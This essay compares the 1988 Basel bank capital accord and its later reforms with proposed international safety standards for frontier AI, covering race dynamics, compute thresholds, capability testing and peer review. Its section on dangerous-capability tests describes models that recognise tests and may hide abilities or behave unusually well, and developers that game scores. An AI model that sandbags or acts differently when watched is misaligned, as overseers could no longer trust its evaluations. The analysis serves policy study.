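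This evidence weakens the claim that Japan as a whole was simply coerced, but it only partly supports Kapstein's account, because a ministry using foreign pressure to overcome its own banks is not quite the same as a country recognizing a common danger. The ministry's strategy also proved a weak basis for carrying out the accord. Tamura finds that Japan implemented it poorly through the 1990s, when bad loans mounted and neither politicians nor officials wanted to expose how little capital the banks had left.

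David Andrew Singer's *Regulating Capital* (2007) gives a general account of why regulators seek international rules. Legislators blame a regulator both when banks look fragile and when strict rules make domestic banks lose business. Usually the regulator can find a domestic rule that keeps both complaints tolerable. When the banking system has had a shock and foreign competition is fierce, no such rule exists, so the regulator seeks an international one that binds the foreign competitors too. American regulators after 1982 fit this account very well.

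If domestic politics explains the accord, its value as a safety measure needs separate evidence. Tarullo, who joined the Federal Reserve's board soon afterwards, asked in *Banking on Basel* (2008) whether harmonising capital rules so extensively was useful at all. Oatley went further and argued that pursuing competitive equality could make banks less safe. Once countries adopt common rules, none can easily fix a bad one until the others agree, and each bargains over how the change would affect its own banks.

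### Whether the field became level

*In Search of a Level Playing Field* (Scott and Iwahara, 1995) compared how the United States and Japan implemented the Basel accord and concluded that it had not significantly levelled competition between the two countries' banks. Governments still differed in how readily they would rescue banks, how they taxed and supervised them, and what their accounting rules let banks report.

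The price of capital differed as well. Jackson and colleagues cite estimates by Steven Zimmer and Robert McCauley that in 1984–90 shareholders required a real return of 12.0% from American banks but only 3.2% from Japanese ones. On these figures, an American bank with 6 million of capital had to earn 720,000 for its owners, while a Japanese bank of the same size with 3 million had to earn 96,000. Making the Japanese bank hold 6 million would raise the amount it had to earn to only 192,000. These estimates are rough, and a bank's borrowing costs probably matter more than the cost of its shares. Still, they suggest that the accord equalised a fairly small part of what made Japanese loans cheap.

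A more direct test is how investors reacted. An event study estimates how much of the change in share prices around an announcement reflects the wider market, and attributes the rest to the news. An early study of 27 banks in four countries, covering twelve announcements, found that the accord hurt American, British and Canadian banks. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (Wagster, 1996) applied the same method to 57 banks in seven countries and eighteen announcements, from the US–UK agreement to the signing of the accord. It found a significant overall effect only for shareholders of Japanese banks, who gained 31.63%.

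If the accord was meant to transfer income away from Japanese banks, investors evidently did not expect it to. Wagster concluded that it had left the Japanese pricing advantage in place. According to Jackson and colleagues, he attributed the gain to the accord's calming hostility towards Japanese banks and in effect ratifying the market share they had won. Oatley and Nabors's main claim is about what American officials intended, and the result doesn't settle that. It also reflects expectations formed during a boom in Tokyo share prices, when bankers assumed that the 45% concession would make the minimum easy to meet.

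That assumption proved badly wrong. The compromise that brought Japan into the accord had made its banks' safety depend on the stock market, and Tokyo's main share index fell from nearly 40,000 at the end of 1989 to around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s. The banks' unrealised gains shrank with it. Salomon Brothers estimated in 1991 that the big Japanese banks would have an average capital ratio of 8.39% if the index stood at 24,500, but 7.40% at 18,500.

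Capital ratios in the G10 countries rose between 1988 and 1996 but ended no closer together. The average rose from 9.3% to 11.2%, and the lowest country's figure rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, almost the 1988 average. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell from 1.6 percentage points to 0.8 by 1992 but was back at 1.6 by 1996. This is a better result for safety than for competitive equality, though market pressure may explain some of the rise, and banks had learned to report ratios that understated their risks. Jackson and colleagues found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the accord had significantly levelled competition.

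Governments also kept finding ways to favour their own banks. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) describes Japan's 1998 land revaluation law as giving the country's banks extra regulatory capital. More recently the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, has complained that lower requirements let European banks lend more cheaply. American bankers made almost word for word the same complaint about Japan. Governments signed the accord for the sake of competitive equality, and it seems not to have mattered much that they never achieved it.

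### The same argument for AI

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies made a version of the bankers' case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow the pace of improvement in frontier models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Amodei and Altman each promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But the leaders held that no company could slow down alone, because it might lose years of work and its place at the frontier while its rivals carried on and the world became no safer.

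For this to lead to a Basel-style agreement, four things have to be true:

1. Making a frontier model safer costs its developer time or money that a less careful rival saves.
2. Developers, and the governments behind them, would accept the cost if their rivals bore it too.
3. Some group of governments can make a common rule reach the rivals that matter.
4. Nobody stands to gain so much from breaking the rule that cheating is worth the risk.

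Some safety measures burden a developer much more than others. Publishing a safety framework takes a few people a few weeks. Holding back a finished model for three months of testing gives competitors three months to overtake it, while the developer keeps paying for its computers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale has strong reasons not to delay its revenue.

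The September statements are some evidence, though not very strong, that developers would accept a shared burden. A company would say "We can't do it alone" whether it sincerely wanted a common rule or wanted an excuse to continue. American bankers in 1983, by contrast, openly opposed higher requirements. Their complaint turned into support for an international standard because Congress had decided to regulate them anyway. Congress has not made a similar decision about frontier AI, so American developers can ask for common rules without facing stricter rules than their foreign competitors in the meantime.

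Much of the inequality they complain of is also domestic. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI are American companies, so an act of Congress could bind them all without a Basel-style committee. The international problem is mainly China, and Amodei's position on China is awkward for the Basel model. He argues that democracies can slow down only so far because of a perceived need to keep a lead over China, and that stronger global agreements are unlikely.

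A government that wants to stay ahead of China wants Chinese developers to remain worse off, so it can't also offer them competitive equality. American banks, by contrast, asked for the same rules as their Japanese rivals, and Japanese banks could comply and go on competing. At most, a lead gives American developers time for extra safety work. If they are six months ahead, they could spend up to six months on it before being overtaken, provided they know how far ahead they are and Chinese developers don't speed up in the meantime. That might be worth doing, but it is a temporary, unilateral policy.

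The threat that moved Japan in 1987 would also be harder to repeat. Japanese banks needed dollars and customers in New York and London. Chinese developers have a huge market at home, and conditions on market entry do little to constrain those that publish their weights. Advanced chips give the United States some leverage over Chinese developers, but it has already used part of it by restricting chip sales to China since 2022. It could offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for agreement on a safety standard, but that would directly contradict its policy of keeping a lead.

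### When being first is worth more than a margin

A bank that loses a loan to a cheaper rival can compete for the next one. Being first might matter far more in AI, especially if AI systems become able to do much of the work of building their successors, because the leader could then use its systems to get further ahead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the laboratories were already racing towards such self-improving systems.

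In a hypothetical example, two equally advanced developers are subject to a common rule requiring safety work that costs each of them $1 billion. If both obey, each has a 50% chance of being first. A developer that secretly skips the work saves the $1 billion and raises its chance to 70%.

If being first is worth $5 billion, a developer that cheats gains $2 billion, made up of the $1 billion it saves on safety work and 20% of the value of being first. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of a little over $4 billion would deter it. If being first is worth $1 trillion, cheating gains it $201 billion, and the fine would have to exceed $402 billion. Equalising the cost of safety work removes only $1 billion of that gain. Bank regulators can mostly ignore this problem because a bank gains little by undercutting a rival.

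Taking away the gains from cheating deters it better than a fine does. If regulators could stop a company that cheated from using its model, they would need to catch only about three in ten cheats to make cheating not worth the risk in the trillion-dollar case. A national regulator with the right powers could impose this penalty on a company, but a committee without legal authority could not force it on a government that had decided to protect its national champion, which is the case where the gains are likely to be largest.

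One reply from supporters of common rules is that if every developer has to spend three more months on testing, the leader stays ahead. A rule that would ruin a company if it followed the rule alone might do it little harm when everyone follows it. This is the strongest argument for the analogy with banking, and it explains why the heads of leading companies might sincerely want such a rule. But the argument depends on how regulators write the rule. If they stop every developer at the same level of capability until better tests exist, the leader gets there first and waits while the others catch up. As Japanese bankers understood in 1987, an equal rule can redistribute a great deal when firms start from different positions.

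People may also overrate being first. If rivals can reproduce each advance within months, the winner gets a few months of higher profits, and the payoffs are closer to those in banking. Nobody knows yet whether a lead in AI research would compound or fade. But governments and developers will act on their fears, and a small chance of permanent defeat may be enough to keep them racing.

The most consequential reply is that the winner of the race may die along with everyone else. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing its alignment methods, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and says that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If racing increases that risk, being first is worth much less, and each side might prefer to hold back as long as it was confident that the other would too. A common rule with good checks could supply that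 confidence. But both sides have to believe in the danger, and each has to believe that the other does. Bank supervisors had Herstatt and the debt crisis to persuade them, whereas estimates like Hubinger's are personal judgements that many people in the industry don't share.

Rivals have accepted checks when more was at stake than bank profits. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987, the year of the US–UK capital agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such cooperation is impossible, but it is a poor argument for the Basel model, because the missile agreement relied on a binding treaty and inspectors, and the Basel model has neither.

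Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a measure that a laboratory can adopt even if its competitors do not. They examined fifty older ways of holding decision-makers to account, and almost all began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They therefore ask each laboratory to publish who can stop a training run or a release, and how much time it spends building models compared with checking them. A laboratory could do this next week with little harm to its competitive position. The proposal is feasible because it does not require laboratories to slow down, but for the same reason it does not slow the race between them.

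## A common measure of risk

If a laboratory published who can stop a training run, outsiders would learn how it makes decisions, but not whether it is as safe as its competitors. A government that accepts costs for its own firms because foreign firms bear similar ones has to be able to compare the two. If the 1988 accord had required only "adequate" capital, every supervisor could have called its own banks adequately capitalized. A number is harder to dispute, provided everyone calculates it the same way. In 1987 Japan's largest banks looked very weak or fairly strong depending on the definition of capital, so the definition mattered as much as the minimum.

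### The capital ratio

The accord's number is a simple fraction:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The percentages applied to a bank's assets are called risk weights. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) uses only five: 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. With the 8% minimum, the requirements for three assets of $1 million each look like this:

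| Asset | Weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | 100% | $1,000,000 | $80,000 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $500,000 | $40,000 |
| Bond of a rich country's government | 0% | $0 | $0 |

A bank that holds all three needs $120,000 of capital against $3 million of assets.

The Committee chose to weight assets by risk rather than compare capital with total assets. It thought weights were fairer to countries whose banks do different kinds of business, and that an unweighted ratio would discourage banks from holding safe assets that they can sell quickly.

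The weights were rough, though. A loan to the soundest company in the country needed the same $80,000 in capital as a loan to a struggling restaurant, which would pay much more interest. A foreign-currency loan to the government of Turkey needed no capital because Turkey belonged to the OECD, while a similar loan to Singapore's government had a weight of 100%. Banks also learned to work around the categories. A promise to lend a company $100 million at any time in the next thirteen months needed $4 million of capital, but a promise lasting up to a year needed none, so banks sold many credit lines that lasted 364 days.

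The Committee warned in the accord that capital ratios on their own "may provide a misleading guide to relative strength". Credit Suisse, for example, reported sound ratios shortly before it failed in 2023.

### Banks' own models

Basel II was meant to make the weights more accurate by letting banks estimate some of the risk themselves, if their supervisor approved. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the method. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower will owe at default and what share of that debt it will fail to recover.

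Multiplying these figures gives the expected loss. If a $1 million loan has a 1% chance of default and the bank would lose 45% of the money, the expected loss is $4,500 a year. The bank should cover that from its income, as an ordinary cost of lending. Capital is for unusually bad years. The bank has to calculate it with the Committee's formula, which is meant to set capital at a level that losses would exceed only about once in a thousand years.

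For this loan, with two and a half years left, the formula requires about $74,000 of capital, close to the old $80,000. If the bank estimates the chance of default at 0.5% instead of 1%, the requirement falls by about a quarter, to about $56,000.

Even a bank that isn't trying to save capital may not have enough data to estimate the chance of default accurately. Suppose it lends to 500 very safe companies. If each has a 0.05% chance of default per year, the bank should expect two or three defaults in a decade; at 0.1%, it should expect five. Ten years of records aren't enough to tell these two cases apart reliably, yet the formula requires about 50% more capital at the higher figure.

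These small differences add up to large gaps in reported capital ratios. Suppose two banks hold identical loans of $100 billion and each has $5 billion of capital. The first bank's models give the loans an average weight of 40%, so its risk-weighted assets are $40 billion and its capital ratio is 12.5%. The second bank's models give an average weight of 55%, for a ratio of 9.1%. Each bank can lose $5 billion before it is insolvent, but the first looks much safer. It could pay its owners nearly $1.4 billion and still report the same ratio as the second.

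### The 2013 study

After the financial crisis, the Committee tried to find out how much of the difference between real banks came from their models. It collected supervisory data from more than 100 major banks and asked 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical loans to governments, other banks and companies. Since the loans were identical, any difference in the results had to come from how the banks assessed them.

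According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky they were. For some outliers, the disagreement was large enough to move a 10% capital ratio as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although most banks fell in a narrower range. Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments, which rarely default, so the banks had few past losses to learn from.

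The study also found that most of the variation in banks' average risk weights reflected real differences in what they owned, as the weights are meant to. But a legal minimum depends on the level of risk as well as the ranking, and the banks disagreed about the level. The exercise also couldn't show which banks were right. If all 32 had been too optimistic to the same degree, their answers would have looked consistent.

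### The leverage ratio and the output floor

One remedy was to add a measure that doesn't use the weights. The leverage ratio divides a bank's Tier 1 capital, which consists mainly of shares and retained profits, by its total exposures, including many commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) gives the minimum as 3%, with an extra requirement for the largest banks. If the two banks in the example have only Tier 1 capital and no other exposures, both have a leverage ratio of 5%, regardless of their models' risk estimates.

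A bank can exploit the leverage ratio too. If it is close to the 3% minimum, it can sell government bonds and make risky loans without needing more capital under this measure. Regulators therefore require banks to meet both ratios, so that each covers some of the other's weaknesses.

The 72.5% output floor directly limits the results banks can use from their models. If the regulators' standard formulas give the example loans an average weight of 80%, the floor is $58 billion. That is above both banks' own figures, so both would have to report a ratio of 8.6%. This removes the misleading difference between their ratios, along with any real information from the models.

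The 2017 package also barred banks from using their own models where the estimates were least trustworthy, including for shareholdings and operational risk. For loans to large companies, banks may still estimate the chance of default but no longer the loss that would follow. These changes restored some of the crudeness that the Committee had spent almost three decades trying to remove from its measure of risk.

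### What an AI measure would lack

Bank losses are measured in money, so a supervisor can add the loss on a bad mortgage to the loss on a bad company loan. A model's ability to break into a computer network and its ability to help someone make a pathogen have no obvious common unit, so a frontier AI standard would probably need several measures. One proposal would combine several indicators into an early-warning index, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

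A capital ratio also compares a danger with the protection against it. Most candidate measures for AI capture only something like the danger. They show that a model might be dangerous enough to need safeguards, but a regulator would need another measure to tell whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, as the Act defines it, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the higher figure as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

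*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) examined how to measure training compute for the EU. One method estimates it from the model's size and training data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and then by six. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The other method estimates it from the hardware used. If 16,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second for 65 days, the total is again about 3.6 × 10²⁵.

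Two inspectors with access to the developer's records should therefore get similar answers. The European Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That is too large for a capital ratio but tolerable when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Without the records, agreement is much harder. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels its compute figures for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "low-precision" because Epoch inferred them from the models' benchmark scores, whereas governments want to use compute to predict what a model can do.

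The bigger problem is that a developer can make a more capable model without using more training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways to stay under a threshold, including building on existing models and using more compute when the model runs. A model that makes many attempts at a problem, or reasons for longer before it answers, might match one that took a hundred times as much compute to train. A newer model also doesn't necessarily need more training compute than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of GPT-5's training, where it got better returns.

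Regulators can close some of the gaps. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with little compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the EU adds the large model's compute to the small model's total. But a regulator would have trouble applying this rule if the large model belonged to a foreign competitor that kept its compute figures secret.

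The case for using compute as a first filter is still strong. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute is an objective measure and that governments can act on it early, whereas tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A regulator can know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Ansari criticizes thresholds as a complete system but accepts them as a way to decide which models need a closer look.

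Training compute is the closest thing AI has to the leverage ratio. Both are crude but fairly hard to misstate to someone with the records. But a compute threshold goes out of date much faster, because a training run of 10²⁵ operations will produce a more capable model as methods improve, while a bank with 3% capital can still absorb the same percentage loss in ten years. An international committee would have to keep revising the threshold by consensus while developers argued about which models it should cover.

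### Dangerous-capability tests

Testing a model for dangerous abilities measures something closer to what governments care about. A tester might ask the model difficult questions about virology, have it try to break into a simulated computer network, or compare how well people do a risky task with and without its help.

The result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while one who allows ten will report a success 89% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Giving the model better tools or instructions can make a similar difference. Like the two banks with different average weights, both testers could be careful and honest and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

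Developers can influence the results too. They can train a model on material that resembles the test, which raises its score without making it much better at the real task. A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous ability can make little effort to bring the ability out, or train the model to refuse the test's questions and count each refusal as a failure.

A stranger problem is that models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether each of 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's range, the newest model scored highest.

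The researchers, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, also found that this measurement is itself hard to compare across models. Questions that brought out one model's ability to spot tests could work hardly better than chance on another. The ranking of the models under study also changed depending on which AI model had produced the real-use records.

A model that recognises a test when asked might still behave as usual. It might also hide an ability, behave unusually well, or act recklessly because it assumes nothing real is at stake. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links these differences to the kind of test a model thinks it is taking. Models that see a request as a test of their capabilities are more likely to comply with it. Testers who only count how often a model mentions being tested will therefore miss part of the effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*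 (2026), a study of 37 models with published weights, concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless testers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

Even if an international standard requires the same test for every AI model, two models' scores may not be comparable if only one of them recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Bank supervisors don't have this problem with loans, because whether a homeowner repays a mortgage doesn't depend on whether an examiner is reviewing the bank's risk model.

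### Developers' own thresholds

The safety frameworks that developers promised in Seoul set thresholds based on what a model would let people do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, calls for stronger safeguards if a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Anthropic's policy at the time referred to significant help for people with a basic technical background. These descriptions are closer to the danger itself than a count of arithmetic operations is. But people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help and how much a novice knows.

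Both companies soon had to decide cases where the evidence was unclear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent in much the same way that July. Both decisions were cautious, to the companies' credit. Another developer with similar test results could have decided that its model needed no extra safeguards because nobody had proved it dangerous. Two assessors can therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether to treat a model as over the threshold.

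A developer's self-assessment resembles a bank's internal model. The company knows its own product best, but it saves money if it finds less risk. The resemblance makes AI self-assessment look worse, because regulators surround banks' models with controls that developers mostly don't face:

- A bank needs its supervisor's approval to use a model for its capital requirement. Most developers can choose their own tests and change them later.
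- A bank supplies estimates, but the Committee supplies the formula that turns them into a requirement. Developers usually write both the threshold and the consequences of crossing it, and they can revise either one. OpenAI's reservation about rivals' safeguards is an example.
- Defaults eventually expose bad estimates. If a bank predicts that 1% of 10,000 borrowers will default in an ordinary year and 3% do, its supervisor can see that something is wrong. A developer that underestimates a rare catastrophe may look right for years.

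Even with those controls, banks' estimates varied enough that regulators imposed a floor. A similar floor for AI might let a developer's own assessment raise its obligations by any amount, but lower them no more than a set amount below the level implied by a standard test or its training compute.

Regulators could also repeat the 2013 study for AI by giving the same models to several developers and AI security institutes, and asking each to rank them separately and decide which cross a given threshold. If the assessors ranked the models similarly but disagreed about which crossed the threshold, a committee would know that it had the same problem as banking and that better definitions might solve it. If they couldn't agree on a ranking, there would be little point in writing a common minimum standard yet.

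### Incident counts

Another approach is to count incidents, such as cyberattacks in which someone used a model or cases where a model got around its restrictions. Incidents happen in real use, so counting them avoids the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

However, a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so ranking companies by reported incidents could punish the more careful one. Companies could also improve their figures by defining incidents narrowly or not reporting them. Investigators might disagree about whether a thousand similar attacks count as one incident or a thousand, and about whether the model made any difference to an attack that might have happened anyway.

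Incident counts also need to be adjusted for the developer's size. A developer with a billion users and 50 serious incidents has a tenth of the incident rate of one with 10 million users and 5 incidents. For models with published weights, often nobody knows how many people use them or what they use them for.

Counting incidents measures the worst dangers only after the harm is done. Even if the risk of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would be a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one. Incident reports are most useful for tracking smaller failures that might be early signs of larger ones, and for checking whether earlier tests predicted anything. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) suggests that the United States and China could develop standards for incident response plans. Such plans don't require the two countries to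 agree on a number. Fort thinks safety thresholds would suit a group of like-minded countries better.

### The measurement network

International work would probably help capability tests the most, since much of the disagreement between testers comes from differences in method that they could settle. The main body doing that work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

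The members have practised testing real models together. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The exercise was meant to develop a shared testing method. Joint exercises can reveal differences between testers that no one would notice if each country tested alone.

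In July 2026 the Network completed its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. Under the guide, testers should define exactly what they are measuring before they choose a test, check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgements, and record each change to the test and its effect on the result.

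The guide's advice on comparability addresses the problem of the two hacking testers. It recommends that all testers grade answers in the same way, but not necessarily that they give every model the same instructions, because instructions that suit one model may hide what another can do. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, testers should look for the conditions in which it performs best. This is sensible, but it makes the results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and an institute with more staff and computing power may find abilities that a smaller one misses.

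The guide leaves out much of what a Basel-style standard for frontier AI would need. It excludes tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools), attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no score at which a model becomes too dangerous. It is written for independent testers whose work should help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence, which is a different purpose from setting a legal minimum.

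The Network may also find it hard to share the tests themselves. Banks could all assess the same hypothetical loans without endangering the public, but detailed questions about making a biological weapon might help someone make one. Developers could also train their models on published questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but keeping such details secret. A government that isn't allowed to see the questions would then have to trust the institute that wrote them.

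The Network intends to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance. That would bring it closer to the most important dangers, since a serious cyberattack or a loss of control would probably involve a system acting over many steps. Tests of agents will be harder to standardise than exam questions, because the result depends on the tools, time and simulated environment the tester provides as well as on the model.

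## Peer review of national rules

Even if governments agreed on tests and thresholds for frontier AI, each would have to write them into its own law and could weaken them, as countries can with the Basel standards. In 2012 the Basel Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which officials from member countries grade one another's bank rules against the Basel text.

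The programme also uses members' own reports to track whether they adopt the standards on time, and it occasionally studies outcomes across countries, as in the 2013 exercise in which 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. The country reviews are the part people most often want to copy for AI.

### One assessment from start to finish

An assessment takes about a year. Under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), it begins with a self-assessment questionnaire, in which the country's regulators compare their rules with the standard. The Committee's secretary general picks a team leader, usually a Committee member or someone of similar rank. The secretariat then recruits assessors from the staff of other members. A review of the rules on risk-weighted assets typically needs six assessors, while a team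 of four can review the leverage ratio in several countries at once.

The leader and the country agree on the scope, the timetable and a sample of banks. The sampled banks should normally together hold at least 60% of the assets of the banks subject to the standard.

The assessors then go through the rules line by line. One flags everything that isn't clearly compliant. A second reviews the flags and drops differences in wording that would have no practical effect. The team sends the rest to the country's regulators with requests for data and explanations. It may visit the country, and it may meet bankers without the regulators present.

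The assessors count only binding rules. A document that isn't formally law can qualify if banks and supervisors treat it as binding and a court would probably uphold it. Where the Basel text leaves a choice to national authorities, the assessors record the choice without grading it. They also record a country's reasons for departing from the text, but even good reasons don't improve its grade.

A country can change its rules during the review. Any change that is final by the cut-off date, a little under three months before publication, counts towards the grade. If a worthwhile amendment needs more time, the country can ask for a delay, normally of no more than three months. The chance to make changes during the review is probably the most useful feature of the programme, because it gives a regulator who already wants to close a gap a deadline to use in persuading colleagues. But it also makes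 the published grades somewhat flattering, because they describe the rules after the corrections. The gaps that remain are mostly ones the country could not or would not close.

A separate group of three or four reviewers checks the draft. The Committee then meets to approve the report by consensus, with any dissenting views in footnotes. The assessed country can comment at the meeting but has no part in the decision. The Committee publishes the report with the country's reply, and later teams revisit the more serious gaps. A country that has fixed them before then can ask for a better grade sooner.

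### Deciding whether a gap matters

Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and, under the Basel text, risk-weighted assets of 100, so its capital ratio is 10%. Its country has left out one requirement, which cuts its risk-weighted assets to 96. The bank now reports a ratio of 10 ÷ 96, or 10.4%, although it has no more capital and its loans are no safer. It could pay 0.4 to its owners and still report 10%. For a bank with risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion under the Basel text, that payment would be $4 billion.

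Assessors estimate this effect for the banks in the sample and combine it with the effects of other gaps. If a second lenient rule cuts risk-weighted assets by another 3 and a rule stricter than Basel adds 5, the bank reports risk-weighted assets of 98 and a ratio of 10.2%. The assessors ignore the stricter rule because the Basel standards are minimums, so a country can't make up for missing one by exceeding another. They work with 93, which gives a ratio of 10.8%.

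Grading countries on how closely their rules match a common text is a reasonable way to enforce it, but the grade is a poor guide to how safe a country's rules are overall. A country with high requirements and a few odd exemptions can get a lower grade than one that adopted every minimum requirement and went no further.

Because of the output floor, two lenient rules may have no effect on a bank's total individually but change it in combination, so the assessors recalculate the total with all the gaps removed at once.

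Many gaps can't be measured numerically, such as a missing rule on who inside a bank must approve its risk models. The team judges these gaps by discussion, and the gaps can lower a grade but never raise it. Assessors also consider whether a gap that is harmless today has a reasonable chance of mattering within three years, for example because it concerns a kind of loan that banks have only begun to make.

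The team gives a grade to each component of the rules and one to the whole:

- **Compliant:** the gaps have no effect on financial stability or fair competition between countries.
- **Largely compliant:** the effect is limited.
- **Partially non-compliant:** the effect is significant. Until 2025 the name of this grade was "materially non-compliant".
- **Non-compliant:** the effect is severe, or the country hasn't adopted the standard.

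The overall grade should normally be no more than one notch above the worst component. In 2014, one component of the European Union's assessment received the lowest possible grade.

### The European Union and the United States in 2014

On 5 December 2014, the Basel Committee published its reports on the two largest banking systems in the West. *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* covered the nine EU countries that were then Committee members. *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* covered one component fewer than the EU report, because American regulators had not adopted the simpler methods for operational risk.

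| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 components | 7 components |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1: banks' own models of credit risk | 2: securitisation, and the standard formula for market risk |
| Non-compliant | 1: counterparty risk | None |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU's worst grade concerned derivatives. An airline might sign a contract with a bank that fixes the price of its fuel. If the airline gets into financial trouble, the contract loses value for the bank long before the airline misses a payment. Basel III added a capital charge for this risk because the Committee estimated that such falls in value had caused about two-thirds of banks' counterparty losses in the financial crisis, and defaults the rest. The EU exempted contracts with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments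 from the charge. Supporters of the exemption argued that banks would pass the cost on to their customers.

The problems with credit-risk models mainly concerned the EU's treatment of loans to companies, small firms and governments. For loans to small firms, the EU multiplied the capital requirement by about 0.76, so a €1 million loan that needed €80,000 of capital under the Basel formula needed only about €61,000 in the EU. Banks that used their own models for other loans could also use the standard risk weight for government bonds. That weight was zero for a member state's debt in its own currency, even though Greece had restructured its debt only two years earlier.

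EU officials already knew about these problems. In October 2012 the Committee had published a preliminary review of the EU's draft rules, which found them materially non-compliant in two respects: the quality of banks' capital and the amount they had to hold against risky assets. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* described the review as unusually blunt and said it had upset Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible. The grade for the definition of capital had risen to largely compliant by 2014, according to A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee assesses the EU implementation of the Basel capital framework*, but the grade for credit-risk models had not improved.

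The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) welcomed the programme and pointed out that the EU applied rules designed for large international banks to all of its 8,000 banks. This was true and unusually ambitious, but it was a weak defence of the exemptions because the large international banks benefited from them too. The programme had given its lowest grade yet to the EU, which was home to 14 of the 30 banks that the FSB considered most important to the global system, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014).

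American regulators had a better excuse for one of their two failures, the one on securitisation, because US law prevented them from complying fully. Securitisation means bundling loans and selling claims on the bundle, and Basel's rules used credit ratings to help determine how much capital banks must hold against those claims. Rating agencies had given high ratings to bundles of American mortgages that later collapsed, so in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings. The regulators used a formula instead.

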